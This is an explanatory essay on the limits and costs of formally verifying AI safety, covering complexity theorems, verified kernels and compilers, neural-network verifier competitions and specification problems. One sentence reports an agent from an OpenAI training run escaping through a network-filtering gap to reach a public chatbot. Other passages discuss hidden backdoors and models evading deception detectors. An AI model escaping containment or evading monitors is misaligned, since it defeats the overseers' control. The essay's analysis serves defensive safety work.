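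Alfonseca and colleagues give another example, which I think supports both sides. A busy beaver is a simple machine with a given number of internal states that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any such machine can, and then stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the exact answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable. This means that larger machines will keep requiring more complex methods, without limit, but it doesn't rule out a proof for any particular machine.

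### The cost of verifying a network

A typical neural network performs a fixed number of steps for each input, so it always halts. The obstacle to proving it safe is the time a proof might take.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, a solution is an input that makes the network violate the property, and checking it only requires running the network once. NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, are the hardest in this class. The known methods for solving them take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

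ReLU networks are this hard to verify because they can encode logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "x and y". The expression 1 − x computes "not x". Any logical formula can be built from these two, so deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is equivalent to deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true.

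An input that triggers a network's fault is a short certificate that the network is unsafe. Proving a network safe means showing that no such input exists, a problem in co-NP, the mirror image of the class NP. If NP and co-NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. Even an AI with unlimited skill at finding proofs couldn't produce a certificate for those networks that is quick to check.

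These results are about the worst networks anyone could construct. But Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through, so there are up to 2^300 combinations. However, their method had to consider only one case for many of the units. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x + 3) and x is always between −1 and 1. Then x + 3 is always positive, so the unit never outputs zero. If 280 of the 300 units had only one case like this, at most 2^20 combinations would remain, or about a million.

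Large language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version in which each attention step copies from a single position, whereas real models blend several. The paper considers the problem of deciding whether a given transformer answers yes to at least one text. If "yes" stands for a forbidden output, this is about the simplest safety question there is, but it is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It is therefore proven that no fast general method exists, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed.

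The proof relies on counting. A small transformer can compare each block of a text with the one before, and accept the text only if it contains all 16 blocks 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111 in order. With n digits per block, the shortest accepted text has 2^n blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such blocks in a grid to construct transformers whose description grows only moderately with n, while the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

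Testers would never come across such a text, but attackers couldn't type it either, and deployed models limit the length of their input. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with such a limit. Proving that they never produce a given output is co-NP-complete, even with only two attention layers. That is still hard in the worst case, but much less so than EXPSPACE. The paper also cites a result by Sälzer and colleagues (2026) that a version of this question is undecidable for two-layer transformers with unlimited input length. The difficulty of verifying a transformer therefore depends heavily on how one idealises it. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformers that can't encode large counters and might be easier to verify. They also note that today's verification tools still largely can't handle transformers.

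Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a paper that applies such results directly to alignment, Agarwal's *No certificate for alignment* (2026). By Großmann's account, Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited. This second result is a limit on testing, like the one the pump's tester faced, and not on proof.

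Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easier, but he argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees because they have to hold in rare and difficult cases. Here he confuses the worst input with the worst system. A guarantee for a particular system has to cover that system's worst input, but it doesn't have to cover the worst system that could have been built.

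A designer can also make verification easier. Anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, which a stranger might never find. Similarly, a programmer who develops a program and its proof together can avoid much of the search a stranger would need to find a proof. Ordinary training provides no such help, since it selects networks for their scores and not for how easy they are to verify. The worst case is also a more realistic concern when the network's producer wants to hide something, such as a backdoor.

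### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A checker that may answer "don't know" escapes Turing's theorem, but there are still limits on what it can do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove one such limit, using these definitions:

- An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains.
- The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. If it makes random choices, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
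- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can rest on proofs, tests or both.
- The system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has a non-zero probability of solving it.

The theorem is that an accurate system that people trust can't have human-level reasoning. Suppose the task is to recognise programs that always halt, and call the system A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes a program P and a record of a run of A. G checks whether the record is of a genuine run in which A concludes that P always halts. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns a different result from P's.

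If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified as halting. But suppose A certifies G itself, and someone gives G its own text and the record of A's run. To halt, G would have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible. So G never halts, and A's certification was wrong. An accurate A therefore never certifies G, although anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G halts.

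The result extends from halting to harmful behaviour, as long as A itself always halts and never behaves harmfully. The problem remains when running time is limited. For any number of steps T, people who trust A have a short proof that a particular program won't halt within T steps, but A has to abstain on that program unless A itself runs for almost T steps. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the new system has its own version of G.

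Relaxing each requirement has a different effect:

- **Trust:** If nobody assumes that A is accurate, the short proof about G loses its premise. A's silence about G then no longer shows that it reasons less well than people do.
- **Accuracy:** If A makes false claims, people may still trust it, but their proof about G rests on a false premise. A modest relaxation isn't enough to escape the theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always halt and only need to give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth. There is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, on which the system always abstains.
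- **Human-level reasoning:** A can be accurate and trusted if it is allowed to fail on instances like G.

A gatekeeper takes the last option and may lose very little. Under this definition, a system that verified every program anyone wanted to use would still not count as reasoning at human level, because of G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting instances, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that query the AI system about itself may become plausible as systems become more general.

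### Trusting a successor's proofs

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same while someone checks it. An AI that rewrites itself, or designs its replacement, could lose a property that somebody had proved. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified, but concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

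This seems too strong, because the theorem is about arbitrary ways of changing, and a designer can restrict how a system changes. Suppose the pump program rewrites itself every night with a new whole-number limit from 1 to 10. It never stops changing, but one short proof covers all its versions.

A natural rule is for an AI to accept a successor only with a proof that the successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examine a difficulty with this rule. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some proof system S, that the action is safe. Before it builds a more capable successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that building the successor is safe. It can't predict what the successor will do, because the successor will find proofs that it can't. It therefore needs a general argument that if S proves an action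 safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents S from providing that argument. For a consistent S that includes basic arithmetic, S can prove "if S proves p, then p" only for statements p that it can already prove. The proof is short if one accepts Gödel's result that no such system can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves p, then p".
2. Add "p is false" to S as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that S doesn't prove p.
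3. If S doesn't prove p, adding "p is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. But if adding "p is false" to S leads to a contradiction, S already proves p.

The AI therefore can't approve all of its successor's future actions in advance. The original AI could avoid this by using a stronger system, made of S plus the axiom that whatever S proves is true. It could then trust a successor that uses S, but that successor could only give the same blanket trust to one with a still weaker system. An AI that starts with 100 such layers runs out after 100 generations, even though the successors are supposed to become more capable.

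In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider infers from Löb's theorem that we can only ever verify the safety of self-improving AI probabilistically. That doesn't follow, because the theorem prevents S from proving that everything it proves is true, but not from proving that a particular, limited verifier is reliable. For example, ordinary mathematics can prove that the dosing verifier's worst-case calculation is correct, so a new AI could replace the old one with that verifier still in place, and Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. People can also keep one simple proof checker for every generation of AI, and trust its axioms for the same reasons that mathematicians do. The obstacle arises when an AI has to justify, by proof alone, giving its successor unrestricted use of its own proof system.

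Another response is to replace certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner using this method eventually becomes confident that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, and it learns to trust its own later probabilities. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the reasoner has high confidence rather than a proof.

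Logical induction doesn't let a safety engineer certify that a system is safe. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also concerns a reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs, so a successor with a different design or different goals would still need a separate argument.

| Theorem | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
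|---|---|---|
| Undecidability of harm (Turing, Rice, Alfonseca and colleagues) | A procedure that correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless" for every program | Proofs for chosen programs; gatekeepers that refuse whatever they can't prove safe |
| Undecidability of safety under self-modification (Gumbau Mezquita) | A general test of whether safety survives an arbitrary modification | Systems that change only in ways that a proof already covers |
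| NP-completeness for ReLU networks (Katz and colleagues) | A fast method for all networks, if the usual beliefs about NP are right | Fast proofs for many actual networks, and for networks that someone designs to be verifiable |
| EXPSPACE-completeness for simplified transformers (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | A fast method for all such transformers when input length has no limit | Easier cases with limited input length or without large counters, though the worst cases stay hard |
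| Incompatibility of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning (Panigrahy and Sharan) | An accurate, trusted system that solves every instance humans can provably solve | An accurate, trusted system that abstains on some instances |
| Löb's theorem | A proof within a system that everything the system proves is true | Proofs about limited verifiers; trust that rests on a stronger system, on human judgement or on probabilities |

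## What has been proved about real software and neural networks, and at what cost?

The limits set by computability and complexity theory don't rule out proofs about particular systems. Engineers have proved strong properties of programs with thousands of lines of code, spending several person-years on each. Their results about neural networks are much narrower and mostly concern what happens when someone changes an input slightly.

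### Verified software

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a single bug in it can expose the whole machine. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, built a small kernel called seL4, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its code behaves as its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and a program called Isabelle checked the proof's roughly 200,000 lines. The team needed about 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and about 20 to prove it correct. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six.

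The theorem assumed the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. The group later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

The computer scientist Xavier Leroy led a project that proved a C compiler, CompCert, correct, meaning that the code it produces behaves only in ways that the original program allows. In 2009 the project had about 42,000 lines, most of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. Testing provides the best evidence that this was worth the effort. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed random C programs to many compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325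 bugs, many of them in widely used compilers. They found a few errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried these methods on vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. One was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A team of professional hackers could take over the original version. Engineers then rebuilt its software on the seL4 kernel, which kept the helicopter's functions separate. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks to attack the new version, starting with control of one part of its computer system. They couldn't break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

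A theorem explains why the team's six weeks of attacks failed. Without it, the failure would only be test evidence, and a better team might have succeeded. The engineers didn't verify everything on board, because the proof that the kernel isolates each part meant that a compromised part could do only limited damage. AI developers need this kind of software to contain models they don't trust, and they can prove that a container works without understanding the model inside. The agent that reached a public chatbot from one of OpenAI's training runs got out through a gap in ordinary network filtering, and the methods used for seL4 could also be used to verify filtering software.

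The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The real figure could be higher, because Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that the length of a proof grows with roughly the square of the size of the statement to be proved. Chip makers have long faced a similar limit. They prove individual circuits correct, such as a division circuit whose proof took a computer seven and a half hours, and rely on simulation to test the whole chip.

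### How to prove something about a network

For a neural network, the usual goal is to prove that no small change to an input can alter the output in a way that matters. The main method calculates how large or small the output could get. If that range is too wide to settle the question, the method splits the problem into smaller cases.

Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons, a and b:

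a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), output y = a − b

Suppose the network raises an alarm if y is above 1.2. The original input, x = 0, gives y = 0 and no alarm. An attacker can change x by up to 2 in either direction. Can the attacker trigger the alarm?

1. **Intervals.** Since x lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This doesn't rule out an alarm. The bound is loose because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single x produces both.
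2. **Straight lines.** On this range, a is never above the line x/2 + 1, and b is never below the line (x − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.5. This is tighter because both lines refer to the same x, but it still isn't enough.
3. **Cases.** If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, a equals x and b is at least x − 1, so y is at most 1. The alarm therefore can't go off.

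The first two steps are forms of bound propagation. The third is branch-and-bound, in which the program splits any case whose bound is too loose and drops a case once its bound is tight enough. If the alarm threshold were 0.9, splitting would never produce a proof, because the input x = 1 gives y = 1. Verification programs therefore also search for inputs that violate the property.

In a network with many layers, loose bounds on one layer make the bounds on the next looser, so the verifier has to split the problem further, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness. They may fail to prove a property that is true, but any property they do prove holds.

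### The 2026 competition

Developers of these programs compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here are its results on some of the problem sets:

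| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets given conditions across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points near a sentence and its rewordings get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
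| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same, with changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when a proof could take anywhere from seconds to days and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

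A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the winner proved all 18 of the properties set for VGG-16 and only 62% of those for the transformers. Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. The transformers had already been made unusually shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

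Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But this set is a poor check on false proofs, because its designers removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers also scored ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, had at least one such answer, though some were missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. It still got full marks on two problem sets because the organisers don't yet require a proof certificate. Ladner and colleagues name requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

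Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this training reduces its accuracy. One problem set uses image classifiers trained with the best current methods for provable robustness. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, one of these networks labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and verification can guarantee the correct label for 66.0%. When the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, the corresponding network labels 57.2% correctly, and verification can guarantee 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 problems in up to 1,000 seconds each.

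These guarantees are also local. Each one covers the surroundings of a particular image, and a new photograph needs a new proof.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation treats a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. Researchers who understand how the network solves its task may be able to use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list.

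There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a brute-force proof of the network's accuracy runs the network on every one. If researchers found that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, they could instead check that the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention. There are only about 4,000 pairs, though further calculations have to bound the errors that this shortcut ignores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of this method, in which a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, this minimum is lower but still valid, so the method can also measure how good an explanation is.

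Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better did allow shorter proofs. But they identified a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation leaves out some of what the weights do, and this remainder looks like noise, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a result by 0.01, shifts in random directions would mostly cancel and total about 0.1, yet the proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a deeper network, this overestimate would grow from layer to layer. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would lack the main attraction of a proof, its worst-case guarantee.

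*Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues studied small networks that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. Their verifier took about 30% as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This is progress on a different task, but the saving is modest, and brute force was still feasible for these networks. Brute force isn't feasible for a language model, so the saving would have to be vastly larger.

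### How far away is a frontier language model?

Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their leading language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to real language models, but only to parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about a network's attention on one input and tries to prove that it also holds for all inputs in a small neighbourhood. One experiment certified the attention of single layers, the first and then the second, around five sample texts in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each sample took about a second for the first layer, so speed isn't the main limitation. The larger problem is that a certificate about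 attention in an early layer doesn't establish what the model will write.

*BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simpler descriptions and measures the error of each one. A computer-checked theorem shows how to combine these errors into a bound on the whole model's error. But the theorem needs a limit on how much each block can amplify a change in its input, and for real models this limit is an assumption. The errors are also measured only on a set of test prompts. The paper therefore explicitly disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs.

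Limits on amplification are unlikely to solve the problem alone, because the limits of successive layers multiply. If each of 22 layers can amplify a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the combined bound is about 7,500, even if the model never amplifies anything by nearly that much. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that training a model to respect strict limits would blur its attention, and that some tasks need sharp attention. It recommends proving properties only for sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern. Otherwise, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every possible text.

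The property to be proved is an even bigger problem than the model's size. In the competition, a specification usually consists of ranges for the inputs and some inequalities about the outputs. Proving that a model does not deceive would require a mathematical definition of deception, which presumably involves what is true, what the model represents as true, and what its answer is meant to make the user believe. The proof would also have to cover every conversation, not just those close to one example. A developer could train a second network to detect deception and prove that its score stays low, but a model that deceives in a way the detector misses would also satisfy that condition.

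The sentence classifiers in the table were checked for a much simpler property. They are small networks meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Their designers took a question, generated rewordings of it, and used a language model to turn each one into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew a box around these points and checked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. It does for only 418 of 1,080 boxes. The other 662 contain counterexamples, but these may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. Even where there is a proof, someone may type a rewording that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

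### Certificates from samples

Another way to get a guarantee for a learned system is to take a random sample and prove a theorem about what the sample shows. This avoids analysing the network's weights and can work for systems of any size, but the resulting error rates are easy to misread.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider simulated robots that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. Some recordings are unsafe, meaning that they exceed a safety budget, so the aim is to select a training set that is mostly safe:

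1. A network learns from comparisons of short clips to score each recording for safety.
2. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen recordings as safe or unsafe.
3. A statistical test uses these labels to decide whether at most 25% of the top-scoring recordings are unsafe. If the test passes, the selection gets a certificate, and the procedure tries to extend it to lower scores. If the first test fails, there is no certificate.

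The theorem guarantees that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. A certificate is false if more than 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming repeated the procedure with 2,000 fresh samples for each setting, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%. But on one task, with a simulated robot called Ant, every certificate it issued was false.

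These results are consistent. Imagine 1,000 laboratories that each run the procedure on Ant with a different sample. The recordings are too unsafe for any selection to deserve a certificate, and 992 laboratories correctly get none. The other eight are unlucky with their samples and get one. The rate of false certificates is 8 in 1,000, far below the 10% limit, but all eight certificates are false. (The figure of eight is only an illustration; the actual rate on Ant was below 1%.)

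The theorem limits the probability that a selection gets a certificate and is bad. Someone who is looking at a certificate wants to know the probability that the selection is bad, given that it got one:

Pr(bad, given a certificate) = Pr(certificate and bad) / Pr(certificate) ≤ 10% / Pr(certificate)

If the procedure issues certificates for 66% of samples, at most about 15% of them are false, but at a rate of 1% the formula gives 1,000%, which sets no limit. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend publishing the estimated certification rate with each certificate, and show how to estimate it from the labels already collected.

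The difference would matter to a regulator who sees only the systems that passed. It also matters if developers can repeat the test. If a bad system has a 10% chance of passing each time, a developer who tests it 22 times with fresh samples has about a 90% chance of getting at least one pass. The theorem doesn't protect against this because it covers only a single run.

The certificate also applies to the training data, not to the robot. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, but the robot that learned from them had an average safety cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The opposite error also occurred, since robots trained with this method stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen tasks but only four tasks got a certificate. A claim about the finished robot requires sampling its own behaviour. Haroon and Fleming did this too, and the resulting bounds on average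 safety cost certified ten of the fifteen tasks. This guarantee is more relevant to safety, but it requires running the robot first and holds only for conditions like those in the sample.

### How far is AI cutting the cost of proof?

Most of the 20 person-years for seL4's proof went into work that AI systems are now learning to do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures this ability. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. (The name is a play on vibe coding, in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept code without a proof.)

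In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark put the overall success rates at 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny's higher rate makes sense because it was designed for verification and hands routine steps to an automated solver. The Rust tasks use a similar tool, Verus, but Rust has more complicated rules about memory. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the proof itself. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 38%, and no other model solved more than 13%.

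Failures matter less in writing proofs than in most uses of AI, because the proof checker identifies them. If a model proves 82% of a system's components correct, people can work on the other 18% or leave them out. A user who gets medical answers from a model that is right 82% of the time can't tell which answers are wrong, and those may do harm. Failed proof attempts use up only computing time, so even a 27% success rate can save a lot of labour.

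Progress has been fast on the easier tasks. One test, DafnyBench, gives the model a program and its specification, and the model has to restore hints that the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in the vericoding study, and that all the models together solved about 96%. It adds that the test doesn't cover repairing a faulty specification or building proofs within a large body of existing code.

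Larger programs are harder to verify because their parts depend on each other. *ConVer* (2026) has a language model write a contract for each function, stating what the function needs and what it guarantees, so that a verifier can check the functions separately. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 7 of 11 programs from a verification contest, and two other models succeeded on 6 each. All three failed on the same four programs, which needed complicated conditions that hold across several functions. Stronger models would probably do better, but seL4's proof also depends heavily on conditions like these.

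AI is also writing the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for two months to write vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Most of the methods it combines were already known, so this is evidence that AI can build good verification software with little human effort, but not that it can overcome the methods' limits.

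The largest demonstration so far is in mathematics, where OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many of them with Lean proofs. Outsiders can't run the model, but they can check those proofs without trusting it or OpenAI. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but this is usually much less work than checking the argument. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

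If proofs become cheap, developers could verify much more than kernels and compilers. Tegmark said in his talk that a project to verify the messaging app Signal was under way. Developers could also redo a proof whenever the code changes, which would have been too expensive at what seL4's proof cost. For AI safety, the most direct benefit would be verified software around a model, such as the isolation that held on Little Bird. Cheap proofs would also help Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with ordinary code, as long as AI can find code that does the same job.

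Automated proof search helps much less with the networks themselves. If a network has no short proof of safety, a better search won't find one, and if a bound is loose because an explanation leaves out part of what the weights do, someone has to find a better explanation. AI may help with this too, but it doesn't yet have a record here comparable to its record in mathematics. People also still have to specify what to prove. The mathematicians who posed the problems in OpenAI's release had stated many of them precisely, and the seL4 team wrote about 4,900 lines of specification for a kernel whose intended behaviour they understood well. To prove that a language model is honest, developers would first have to write a comparable specification of honesty.

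## What can still go wrong when the proof is correct?

Suppose developers write a specification of honesty, and a trusted checker accepts a proof that their system meets it. The system could still do harm if the specification leaves something out, if the world model is wrong, or if the machine in the data centre differs from the one the proof describes. Even without these faults, the system won't protect people if customers prefer a cheaper one without a proof.

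### Specifications that miss the harm

A drug pump that always sends 0 to the motor satisfies the specification "the flow never exceeds 10 millilitres per hour". The proof is trivial, and a patient who needs the drug gets none. A doctor can easily repair this specification by adding a minimum flow. It is much less clear that anyone could list every requirement for an AI system that can do harm in thousands of ways.

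*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three cases:

- People write down what safe behaviour is, and a computer can work with what they wrote. The pump's limit is an example.
- People write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no computer can work with it. An example might be "the system never does anything its owner would object to if she knew all the facts".
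- Nobody ever manages to write it down.

Formal verification applies only in the first case. According to the post, better tools could move some specifications from the second case to the first, but a method that takes ten times as much engineering effort is impractical. Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI aims for the first case, but the post considers his principles still far from mathematically precise. The post is pessimistic about verification as a way to prevent AI catastrophes. It also warns that a proof can make matters worse, because people who trust it may stop looking for harms that the specification omits.

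A researcher who builds testing tools replied in a comment on the post that writing safety properties down is useful even without proofs, because it forces people to clarify what they mean and a computer can then search for violations. This is a good reason to write specifications, but it supports better testing more than it supports guarantees.

Großmann doubts that human values can ever supply a fixed target. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. What they want also changes, partly because of AI systems. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept more independence in them than they would have before.

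Disagreement can make a reasonable-sounding specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a specification rules out every policy that a majority would trade for another, it rules out all three. Großmann cites more general results of this kind. He also considers having AI follow principles chosen by a fair process, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

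A specification can also go out of date. In Großmann's example, an AI helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. No proof written before then could have accounted for the pathogen.

These arguments are strong against a complete specification of what humans want but weak against narrow specifications. People with opposing politics can agree that an AI agent in a sealed test should not reach the internet. Großmann himself accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

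Some properties that sound narrow are very hard to specify. A participant in the debate over formal verification compared the claim that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once with the claim that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The motor claim concerns only the program's own behaviour, and the program's author can prove it with known methods. To prove the server claim, someone would have to describe every other system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Proofs are therefore much better at protecting a system from the world than at preventing the system from doing harm, and most fears about advanced AI concern the harm it might do.

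### World models that are wrong

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses its criticism on the world model, as does *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered both with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

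Dickson starts from the premise that proofs are about symbols. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code, but not the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. He adds that a proof that a car will never crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably be selling them.

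He expects the threats that matter most to be the hardest to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain, finished in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

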